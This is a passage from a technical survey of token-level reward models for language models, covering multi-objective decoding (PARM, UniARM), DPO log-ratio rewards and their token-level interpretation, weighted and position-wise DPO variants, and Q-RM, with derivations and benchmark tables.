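The difference from GenARM is clearest for a pair on which two objectives conflict. Suppose the first response is more helpful and the second more harmless, and let $\alpha$ be the weight on helpfulness. If $p$ is the model's probability that the first response wins, the gradient with respect to the scaled score difference is

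$$-\alpha(1-p)+(1-\alpha)\,p=p-\alpha$$

This is the gradient for a soft label of $\alpha$. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, training settles at $p=0.7$. In GenARM, each model has a hard label for this pair, and training keeps widening the gap between its scores for the two responses. The balance between the models in decoding then depends partly on how much each training run widened that gap.

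To make billions of parameters depend on a few weights, PARM modifies LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $\theta_0$ and trains a small correction $BA$, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. PARM puts a small square matrix between them:

$$\theta=\theta_0+s\,\big(B_1W_1A_1+B_2W_2(\alpha)A_2\big)$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. The first correction is the same for all users. In the second, a linear layer computes $W_2$ from the user's weights. This takes about as many trainable parameters as one of GenARM's models.

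The main test again used Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, with 11 different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Hypervolume is the area of helpfulness and harmlessness scores that at least one of the 11 results matches or beats on both measures, starting from a fixed reference point. Mean inner product is the average score after weighting helpfulness and harmlessness as the user asked. The table also includes results from a 2026 successor, UniARM, which repeated the test with a shorter limit on answers.

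| Method | Hypervolume, PARM's test | Mean inner product | Hypervolume, UniARM's test | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 |

Joint training accounts for only part of PARM's gain. A jointly trained model with a simpler adapter from earlier work reached a hypervolume of 101.81 and a mean inner product of 1.62. The rest of the gain came from PARM's new adapter, although PARM also trained for two epochs and GenARM for one. When the same 7-billion-parameter reward models guided Alpaca-65B, PARM's lead in hypervolume was smaller, at 121.73 against 114.76.

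Lin and colleagues expect decoding to be $k$ times faster with one reward model instead of $k$, but that speedup applies only to the reward model's share of the work. With three objectives and a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model guiding a 7-billion-parameter language model, using one reward model instead of three cut the time to generate 512 tokens from 48.4 to 39.0 seconds.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, argue that PARM's two corrections interfere with each other, because the shared one can pick up features of a single objective and the other can miss them. UniARM has only a shared correction, and then rescales and shifts its output $\mathbf{h}'$:

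$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=(1+\boldsymbol\gamma)\odot\mathbf{h}'+\boldsymbol\eta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. A small network computes $\boldsymbol\gamma$ and $\boldsymbol\eta$ from a weighted average of embeddings of short descriptions, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The user's weights therefore adjust features that all objectives share.

UniARM also adds a Bradley-Terry loss, weighted by $\lambda$, on a label for which response is better overall. To choose the label, it sums each response's scores on the objectives, weighted by the user's preferences, and picks the response with the higher total. For the conflicting pair above, with $\alpha=0.7$, $\lambda=0.5$ and an overall label for the more helpful response, training now settles at $p=(0.7+0.5)/1.5=0.8$ instead of 0.7, a stronger preference for the response that suits the user better. Without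 this loss, hypervolume was 123.53, so the new adapter accounts for most of the gain over PARM.

One of the paper's example prompts is a request for ways to vandalise a classroom. As the weight on harmlessness rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the harmlessness score of PARM's answers rose from −36 to 16, then hardly changed at higher weights. UniARM's score rose from −16 to 9 over the same range and reached 18 at full weight. A user adjusting the weight with a slider would want UniARM's smoother change, though this is only one prompt.

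UniARM's lead over PARM was smaller in its other tests. With Alpaca-65B as the frozen model, UniARM's mean inner product was 3.76 and PARM's was 3.52. With three objectives and a 13-billion-parameter frozen model, UniARM's hypervolume was 125.62 and PARM's was 119.16, and both ran at the same speed.

Reward models scored the answers in both papers, and Xie and colleagues also used reward models to label their training pairs, so the results partly measure agreement with automatic scorers. The mean inner product also seems sensitive to the set-up, because GenARM's rose by 0.98 between the two papers, more than the 0.83 gap between UniARM and PARM.

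### Vision-language models

Vision-language models often mention objects that aren't in the image they are asked about. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies GenARM's method to this problem under the name TITA, with the image as part of the prompt. The abstract describes the reward as a log ratio between the reward model and the frozen model, but the loss and the decoding rule use plain log probabilities, as in GenARM.

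The preference pairs need no human labels. The rejected response is the model's answer to a question about the original image. To produce the preferred response, the model answers the same question about several altered copies of the image, such as cropped or higher-contrast versions, and merges these answers into one. GPT-4o preferred the merged answer in 97% of pairs from one source dataset and 85% from the other.

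TITA also handles reward models whose vocabulary differs from the frozen model's, where the product of probabilities can't be computed directly. It converts the reward model's most likely tokens to text, splits that text into the frozen model's tokens, and transfers the probabilities to them. The match is approximate because one token in one model's vocabulary may correspond to several in the other's.

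TITA used a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to guide LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoding. The share of image captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 48.8% to 20.3%, and accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, rose from 85.9% to 91.7%. SeVa, which fine-tunes the whole model on self-generated pairs, had a similar share of faulty captions (20.5%) but reached only 86.7% on POPE. Training took 0.4 hours for TITA and 7.5 hours for SeVa. MARINE, another guided-decoding method, had a lower share of faulty captions than either (17.8%).

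On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TITA lowered the share of faulty captions from 37.1% to 10.5% and raised the time per answer from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. Critic-V, which has a second model criticise complete answers, reached 18.1% and took 7.9 seconds per answer.

Guidance from the reward model worked best at moderate strength. The exponent on the reward model's probability sets how much this smaller model influences the answer. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, LLaVA's score rose from about 30 to 39 as the exponent increased from 0 to 0.6, then fell at higher values. Chen and colleagues attributed the decline to too much reliance on the reward model.

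## Reward as the change in a token's probability: direct preference optimization

GenARM's rewards mix a token's quality with its predictability, so a rare word scores badly even where it is the right word. Subtracting a reference model's log probability for the same token removes much of this effect. The reward is then the change in the token's log probability since training began, times a scale factor $\beta$:

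$$\hat r_t=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big]$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and on the response before token $t$. A token with a probability of 0.01 in both models now gets a reward of 0 instead of −4.6, and a token that training made more likely gets a positive reward. This log ratio comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023 to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

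### From the penalised objective to a loss

The usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales by a constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives the second equation:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

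Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over all possible responses, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss because both responses have the same prompt. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$L=-\log p,\qquad p=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in y_w}\hat r_t-\sum_{t\in y_l}\hat r_t\Big)$$

This is the summed Bradley-Terry loss again, with log ratios as the token scores. The policy and the reward model are the same network.

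The reference model is frozen, so its log probabilities are constants and drop out of the derivative of a token's reward. The gradient for the logit of token $v$ therefore has the same form as in GenARM: $-\beta\,(1-p)\,(\mathbb{1}[v=y_t]-\pi_v)$ in the preferred response, with the opposite sign in the rejected one. The reference model affects this gradient only through the prediction error $1-p$, which scales the gradient from each pair.

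Suppose that after "It is" both models start with a probability of 0.3 for "5" and 0.4 for "6", and that $\beta=1$. GenARM starts with $p=0.43$, because "6" is more likely than "5". DPO starts with $p=0.5$, as it does for every pair, because no probability has changed yet. If training brings both tokens to a probability of 0.35, GenARM's $p$ is 0.5. DPO's rewards are then 0.15 for "5" and −0.13 for "6", so its $p$ is 0.57. DPO can therefore rank a pair correctly while the policy is still more likely to write the wrong answer.

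Typical values of $\beta$ are much smaller. With $\beta=0.1$, the two sums of log ratios must differ by 22 to give the label a probability of 0.9. Small changes on hundreds of tokens or large changes on a few can produce that difference.

### Reading the log ratio token by token

The 2023 derivation treats the whole response as a single choice, so it gives no meaning to the log ratio of one token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rederives DPO with a choice at every token. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is the prefix with that token added. Each token earns an unknown reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the Bradley-Terry model applies to the total reward of each response.

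In this setting the best policy under the KL penalty satisfies

$$\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t),\qquad V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta}$$

Here $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the Q-value and value under the best policy, with the penalty included. The value is a soft maximum of the Q-values, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Bellman equation then links each Q-value to the value one step later:

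$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The value after the last token is zero. Putting this expression for $Q^*$ into the equation for the policy gives the meaning of a single log ratio:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

So a token's log ratio is its own reward plus the change in value that it causes. When we add these up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum telescopes to

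$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The remaining value, $V^*(s_0)$, depends only on the prompt. It cancels between the two responses and leaves the DPO loss.

A small example shows what the log ratios add. Suppose the reference model begins half its responses with "It is" and the other half with a refusal. After "It is", it writes "5" with probability 0.75 and "6" with probability 0.25. The reward is 1 for "5" and 0 for everything else, and $\beta=1$.

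| Token | Own reward | Value before | Value after | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| is | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.83 |

The token "It" receives no reward itself, but its log ratio is positive because choosing it avoids the refusal. The log ratios of "5" and "6" are close to their ordinary advantages of 0.25 and −0.75. The best policy's log ratios therefore assign credit to individual tokens, even when the whole reward arrives at the end.

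Rafailov and colleagues also prove that log ratios can express the preferences that any token-level reward produces, though many different token rewards produce the same preferences. The equations hold for the best policy, $\pi^*$, but a DPO run produces a policy that fits a limited number of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every language model is the best policy for some token reward, so a reward's log-ratio form is no evidence that it is the right reward. They write that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

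### A summary with errors put in

Rafailov and colleagues tested credit assignment with Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after DPO training on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone who had been offered 38k for an entry-level job wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its log ratio. Both errors stood out, the second even though it followed the first, while the other tokens kept similar rewards.

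They call this evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies. A few coloured summaries can't establish how often the model finds an error or how often it marks a harmless token.

A second experiment tested the log ratios indirectly. If the policy's log probabilities contain the future reward, searching for a likely response amounts to searching for a highly rewarded one. Keeping the five most likely partial responses at each step raised the policy's win rate against human-preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 15%. Wider searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, as expected when a search exploits errors in a learned reward.

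The same ratio can guide a different, frozen model by multiplying that model's probability for each candidate token by $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the guidance. Like GenARM's guidance, this scores the whole vocabulary at once, but it requires a pass through two extra models.

### Token rewards for PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, used a finished DPO model to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), gives each token the reward

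$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty on the policy being trained. The last token also gets a score from a small response-level reward model, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tried several ways of distributing the reward. The win rates below are corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

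| Reward for PPO | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level score at the end (ordinary PPO) | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO's rewards, all paid at the end | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO's rewards, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards, paid at each token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| Response-level total, spread by DPO rewards | 27.52 | 19.2 |

In the last row, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the sum of the DPO rewards at the final token, so the total for each response equaled the score from the response-level model. That version did about as well as full RTO. The DPO model therefore helped by giving PPO earlier feedback on whether a response was going well, and its total reward for the complete response hardly mattered. The segment experiments of Yin and colleagues suggested the same.

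DPO on its own reached 17.40% and 13.2%. SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, reached 25.46% and 14.5%, so RTO's lead over the best method without reinforcement learning was small on AlpacaEval 2.

RTO also matched ordinary PPO with an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO levelled off. Zhong and colleagues prove that token rewards make it easier to search for the best response. With 2 possible tokens and 3 positions, someone who sees only the total reward for each response may have to try all 8 responses. If each token's reward is its log probability under a strong model, and that model gives the best response a probability of at least a half, 4 tries are enough. The proof assumes exact token rewards, but in practice a DPO model has to estimate them from labels on complete responses.

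### Step scores from right and wrong answers

The log ratio doesn't need preference pairs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained it on mathematical solutions marked only right or wrong. If $r(y)$ is the sum of a solution's log ratios and $l$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$L=-l\log\sigma(r(y))-(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big)$$

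The gradient of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ is $\sigma(r(y))-l$. At the start of training every $r(y)$ is 0, so this gradient is −0.5 for a right solution and 0.5 for a wrong one. The gradient with respect to each token's log probability is $\beta$ times that value. Director copies the label onto every token and trains each output to predict it, whereas this loss constrains only the sum of the token rewards.

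The score of a step is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. To justify this, Yuan and colleagues prove an identity for the running total $q_t$ of the log ratios up to token $t$:

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

The expectation is over the reference model's possible completions of the solution. The paper calls the result a Q-value, but it is a soft maximum. If two completions are equally likely, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0, their ordinary average is 0.5. The formula gives 0.62 with $\beta=1$ and 0.97 with $\beta=0.05$, the value used in training. With $\beta$ that small, a step scores well if any likely continuation does.

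The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, because the probabilities of all the possible endings add up to 1 in both. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own scores for complete solutions, including unlabelled ones, but not that those scores are correct, which depends on training.

The experiments used 33,000 problems, with eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward model then ranked up to 64 new solutions to problems from MATH, a standard test set, by their worst steps to choose the best one. It beat a version of Math-Shepherd, which labels every step by sampling continuations from it and checking their answers. Math-Shepherd's data collection took 38.8 times as much computation as training a model on final answers. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit model's training did not improve it further.

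Adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems, but the cross-entropy version worked even with one solution per problem, where pairs are impossible. These tests measure how well a model chooses between complete solutions. A model could choose well without giving its lowest score to the step that contains the mistake.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other ways to get step scores without step labels, such as guessing each step's label from the final answer. A practical advantage of the log ratio is that collecting new training data requires only checking the answer. PRIME (*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, 2025) uses this in reinforcement learning. To keep the token reward model current as the policy improves, PRIME checks the policy's new answers and updates the reward model on the results with the same cross-entropy loss. Yang and colleagues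 had retrained their reward model in rounds for the same reason. PRIME doesn't need the new texts to be ranked, but it does need tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Weights inside preference training

DPO adds up its log ratios with equal weight. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, run DPO once, record the token rewards $\hat r_t$ of the finished model, and then train a new policy with these rewards as weights:

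$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in y_w}(1+\alpha\hat r_t)\,\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\sum_{t\in y_l}(1-\alpha\hat r_t)\,\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)$$

Each log ratio is for the token at position $t$. If the first run doubled a token's probability and $\beta$ was 0.1, then $\hat r_t=0.07$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the token has a weight of 1.03 in a preferred response and 0.97 in a rejected one.

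As long as the weight is positive, the loss still pushes up the probability of a token with a negative reward in a preferred response, but less than it does for neighbouring tokens. Zhu and colleagues say that such a token will become less likely, but the formula doesn't directly cause this.

Multiplying out the brackets shows what the weights add to DPO. The extra term is

$$\alpha\beta\sum_{t}\hat r_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

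with the sum over the tokens of both responses and a plus sign for both. The new policy can lower its loss by raising whatever the first DPO model raised and lowering whatever that model lowered, regardless of which response the token is in. In part, then, TGDPO trains the policy to imitate the first model.

This may explain why TGDPO still performed well when trained until its loss stopped falling. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training DPO to that point reduced its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 41.7% to 30.7%, and SimPO's fell to 4.6%, while TGDPO reached 43.9%. On Arena-Hard, TGDPO scored 34.3%, compared with 30.4% for DPO at its best setting.

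The quality of the first model's rewards made little difference. Rewards from a much weaker DPO model, with a win rate of 34.8%, still led to a win rate of 42.8%. Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness, which it is for a developer, but it also means that the results are little evidence of whether the weights identify the right tokens.

#### A comparison at every position

TGDPO changes the weights in a comparison of totals. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, replace that comparison with one at each position. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes that the third token of the preferred response tends to beat the third token of the rejected one, and so on. In its logistic form the loss is, up to a constant factor,

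$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\big([\hat r_t^{w}+\beta\log Z_t^{w}]-[\hat r_t^{l}+\beta\log Z_t^{l}]\big)$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. The terms $Z_t^w$ and $Z_t^l$ measure how good the two prefixes already are. They would cancel if the prefixes were the same, but after the first difference they aren't. Without this correction, training would credit the next token with an advantage that the response had already gained. One version of TBPO trains a small extra head to predict $\log Z_t$, and the other estimates a similar correction from the divergence between the two models.

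DPO computes one prediction error for all the tokens of a pair. TBPO computes one at each position, so training can stop adjusting the model's predictions at one position while still adjusting them at another. The experiments replace the logistic loss with a more flexible one adapted from *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025). A setting in that loss controls whether training concentrates on confident or uncertain comparisons.

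Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimising their loss recovers the best token-level policy if their preference model is true. The model can't be exactly true, because it treats the probability that one response beats another as the product of the probabilities at each position. Where both responses have the same prefix and the same token, the probability at that position is a half. Two responses that share their first ten tokens would therefore each have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the other, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as a surrogate for the whole-response preference, which is the safer reading.

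Llama-3-8B averaged 70.5% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning when trained with TBPO, compared with 66.2% with DPO and 67.9% with TDPO, an earlier token-level variant. On school mathematics problems, the TBPO model scored 79.2% and the DPO model 74.2%. On Mistral-7B the average rose less, from 59.3% to 61.0%. The two ways of estimating the correction gave nearly equal results.

### Rewards on line breaks

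The paper introducing Q-RM, a rival token-level reward model, reports that DPO's log ratios can be large on line breaks and punctuation, which rarely decide which response is better. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) argues that these log ratios came from a model early in its training. In its own DPO run, the ranking of tokens by log ratio settled gradually, and only 56% of the tokens ranked highest early on were still among the highest at the end.

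A ranking that has stopped changing can still be wrong. Near the end of training, any ranking resembles the final one, because the model that produces it is nearly the final model.

Their second reply is to discount unreliable positions. Suppose each log ratio is a true reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weights that give the least noisy total, for a fixed amount of signal, are

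$$c_t\propto\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Neither quantity is observable, so Zhao and colleagues substitute the size of the log ratio for the first and the reference model's entropy for the second. Entropy is high where the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens, and there small changes in the policy can move the log ratio a lot. In the running example, the entropy is 0.56 after "It is" and might be 2.24 at the start of a new phrase. If a token at each position has a reward of 0.2, the simple ratio of reward to entropy gives the token after "It is" four times as much weight as the other.

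In their data, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's log ratio varied over the second half of training. That is good evidence that log ratios are unstable at uncertain positions, though stability over training isn't the same as accuracy.

The simple ratio becomes huge when entropy is near zero, so Se-DPO has a tiny network compute each weight from the two inputs. It rescales the weights to average 1 within each response and puts them into the DPO loss:

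$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in y_w}c_t\hat r_t-\sum_{t\in y_l}c_t\hat r_t\Big)$$

The first 4% of training uses ordinary DPO, and after that the weights change with the policy at every step. Training takes about 7% longer than DPO. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "Fixed weights" is a version that computes the weights once and keeps them.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench score |
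|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Fixed weights | 41.2 | – | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Updating the weights accounts for most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. The drop on MT-Bench is large, and a similar run with labels from another reward model suggests that it comes from mathematics and coding. In that run, Se-DPO scored 3.9 for mathematics and 4.6 for coding, compared with 9.6 for writing. A single wrong token can spoil an answer in mathematics or coding, so token weights would ideally help most there. On two smaller models, for which Zhao and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, Se-DPO and TGDPO scored about the same.

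The learned weights still favoured line breaks in poems, where they carry structure. In code, the weights favoured variable names over comment markers. These are again individual examples.

### What the reference model builds into the reward

A token's log ratio has an upper limit because its probability can't exceed 1. A token that the reference model gave a probability of 0.99 can gain a reward of at most about $0.01\beta$, while one that started at 0.01 can gain up to about $4.6\beta$. Neither reward has a lower limit. A correct and obvious token therefore gets almost no reward, though the same token could get more if the reference model had given it a lower probability. This makes the reward suitable as an advantage, which measures improvement over what was expected, but not for comparing the quality of two tokens in a finished text.

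Zero isn't a neutral score either. The log ratio at any prefix, averaged over the reference model's choices of next token, equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the example above, the scores of 0.17 for "5" and −0.83 for "6" average −0.08 when weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that in this case the preferred responses' average reward should fall during training. It did in their run, though the rejected responses' reward fell further. Many tokens in good responses will have negative rewards for this reason alone, and TGDPO treats such tokens as bad.

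Scoring also requires a pass through both models. Yuan and colleagues found that omitting the reference model during scoring caused little or no loss of accuracy if the reward model was trained from a strong model that had already learned from preferences, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Surface wording

A more serious objection concerns the softmax. Several groups had noticed that DPO-style reward models rank new responses less accurately than models with a linear head, although both can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss. Razin and colleagues investigated why by examining how one training step on a pair changes the score of another response.

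They hold the hidden representations fixed. With a linear head, a step of size $\eta$ changes the other response's score by

$$\Delta r=\eta\,(1-p)\,\bar{\mathbf h}^{\top}(\mathbf h_w-\mathbf h_l)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf h}$ is its hidden representation. Only the representations count. If "five" and "5" have similar ones, raising the score of one raises the other.

For a log-ratio reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token $a$ in the other response with a token $b$ in the training response. Each pairing multiplies the similarity of the two prefixes by a coefficient:

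$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi(a\mid\text{prefix of }b)-\pi(b\mid\text{prefix of }a)+\sum_v\pi(v\mid\text{prefix of }a)\,\pi(v\mid\text{prefix of }b)$$

Pairings with the preferred response count positively, and those with the rejected response count negatively. Suppose "Sure" and "Certainly" each have a probability of 0.4 after both prefixes, and nothing else is likely. Then $\rho$ is about 0.52 if $a$ and $b$ are both "Sure", and about −0.48 if one is "Sure" and the other "Certainly". A preferred response that contains "Sure" lowers the reward of "Certainly", because in a softmax, raising the probability of one word takes probability from the other. The effect is stronger when the two words are more interchangeable.

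Razin and colleagues prove that, for responses of one token, the log-ratio model's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at exactly 50%, even after it has fitted the training pairs perfectly. For example, training on "5" over "6" changes only those two logits. The log probabilities of "five" and "six" after the same prefix change by the same amount, through the normalising term, so their order never changes. A linear head can rank unseen tokens correctly if the hidden representations separate good from bad.

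The first experiment tested this with longer responses. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this time training the hidden representations too. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the linear head still scored 100%, but the log-ratio models scored about 2%, far below chance, so training had taught them to prefer the paraphrased disagreement.

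With realistic data the gap was smaller. The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
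| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on mathematics, the log-ratio models were nearly perfect on familiar solutions but close to chance on solutions in another style. The third row shows a 10-point difference in the opposite direction, and Razin and colleagues do not determine why.

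They also found that a log-ratio model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which is evidence against one explanation for the gap. When trained to recognise closed routes that visit every point of a graph once, the log-ratio model was right 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce a single correct route. The linear head was right 98.0% of the time. The gap remained when they removed the reference model, so the objection extends to GenARM, whose reward has no reference model. It also remained when they trained the linear head on the representations of all the intermediate tokens, which is encouraging for scalar heads that score every token.

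All these tests rank complete responses, so they don't directly measure how well a log ratio scores one token. Some uses also avoid the weakness. In Zhong and colleagues' last experiment, an ordinary reward model set the total reward, and the log ratios affected only when PPO received it. In TGDPO and Se-DPO, the weights apply to the same responses that the log ratios came from, so the log ratios are never used on new wording.

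The step scores of Yuan and colleagues are more exposed, because their reward model has to score solutions it wasn't trained on. They trained it on solutions from one language model and used it to choose among solutions from three, including one much weaker and one much larger than the one that produced the training data. It still beat the competing reward models on average. This result may not carry over to chat, because solutions to the same problem share most of their symbols whoever writes them, while chat responses can be paraphrased much more freely.

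## Training logits as estimates of future reward: Q-RM

Another way to avoid the problems of log-ratio rewards is to train a separate scoring model and use its raw logits as token scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a model, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. They argue that its logits act as Q-values, so a token's score includes the reward expected from later tokens. Policies trained with Q-RM solved more mathematics problems than policies trained with five other reward models. However, the derivation gives little support to the claim that the logits act as Q-values.

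### Whether one model should both write and score

Chen and colleagues claim that writing text and scoring it are conflicting jobs, because a language model can give high probability to tokens that make an answer wrong. They add that DPO's reference model requires extra computation and can produce outlier rewards.

The point about likely tokens applies better to GenARM, whose reward is a plain log probability, than to DPO, whose log ratio removes much of the effect. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training the preferred response had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs. DPO's rewards are therefore already quite separate from how likely the policy is to generate a response.

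Razin and colleagues, whose log-ratio model recognised closed routes that it couldn't write, also prove that a model can score well without writing well. A log-ratio model can score every correct response at least $m$ above every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{m/\beta}$. With $m=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the factor is about 148, so a chance of one in a million rises to at most about one in 7,000. They explain the weakness of log-ratio models by arguing that a softmax ties the reward to exact wording. This is a better argument for Q-RM, because its scores don't pass through a softmax.

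### From log probabilities to averaged logits

Q-RM takes a prefix $s_t$ and one candidate token $a_t$ and outputs a logit $Z(s_t,a_t)$. A softmax over the logits of all candidates would give a probability distribution $\phi$. Chen and colleagues call $\phi$ a discriminative policy because it scores tokens rather than generating them.

Q-RM assumes that $\phi$ is the best policy for some unknown token reward $r$, under an objective that adds an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$. As in the token-level DPO derivation, $\beta\log\phi^*$ for the best policy $\phi^*$ equals the Q-value minus the value of the current prefix. Without a reference model, the Q-value is the token's reward plus the value of the next prefix.

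Their preference model compares the average token reward of the two responses, to keep length from affecting the result. Solving for $r$ and averaging over the $T$ tokens of a response gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\frac{V^*(s_0)}{T}+\frac1T\sum_t\beta\log\phi^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The starting value $V^*(s_0)$ would cancel between the two responses with totals, but with averages it cancels only if the responses have the same length. Otherwise it leaves a term $\delta=V^*(s_0)\,(1/T_l-1/T_w)$, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses.

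Computing $\log\phi^*$ requires the normalising term $\log\sum_a e^{Z(s_t,a)}$, which means scoring the whole vocabulary at every position. Chen and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They first split the term into the highest logit at that position, $z_t$, and a remainder:

$$\log\sum_a e^{Z(s_t,a)}=z_t+\log\sum_a e^{Z(s_t,a)-z_t}$$

The remainder equals minus the log of the top token's probability, and they prove that it lies between zero and the entropy of $\phi^*$. Assuming that this entropy is close to zero, they drop the remainder. They then collect what is left, apart from the logits of the realised tokens, into one quantity:

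$$\gamma=\delta+\beta\,\big(\bar z^{\,w}-\bar z^{\,l}\big)$$

Here $\bar z^{\,w}$ and $\bar z^{\,l}$ are the averages of the highest logits along the two responses. This quantity differs from pair to pair, but they replace it with a constant. The final loss is

$$L=-\log p,\qquad p=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar Z^{w}-\bar Z^{l})-\gamma\big),\qquad \beta=0.2,\quad \gamma=2.0$$

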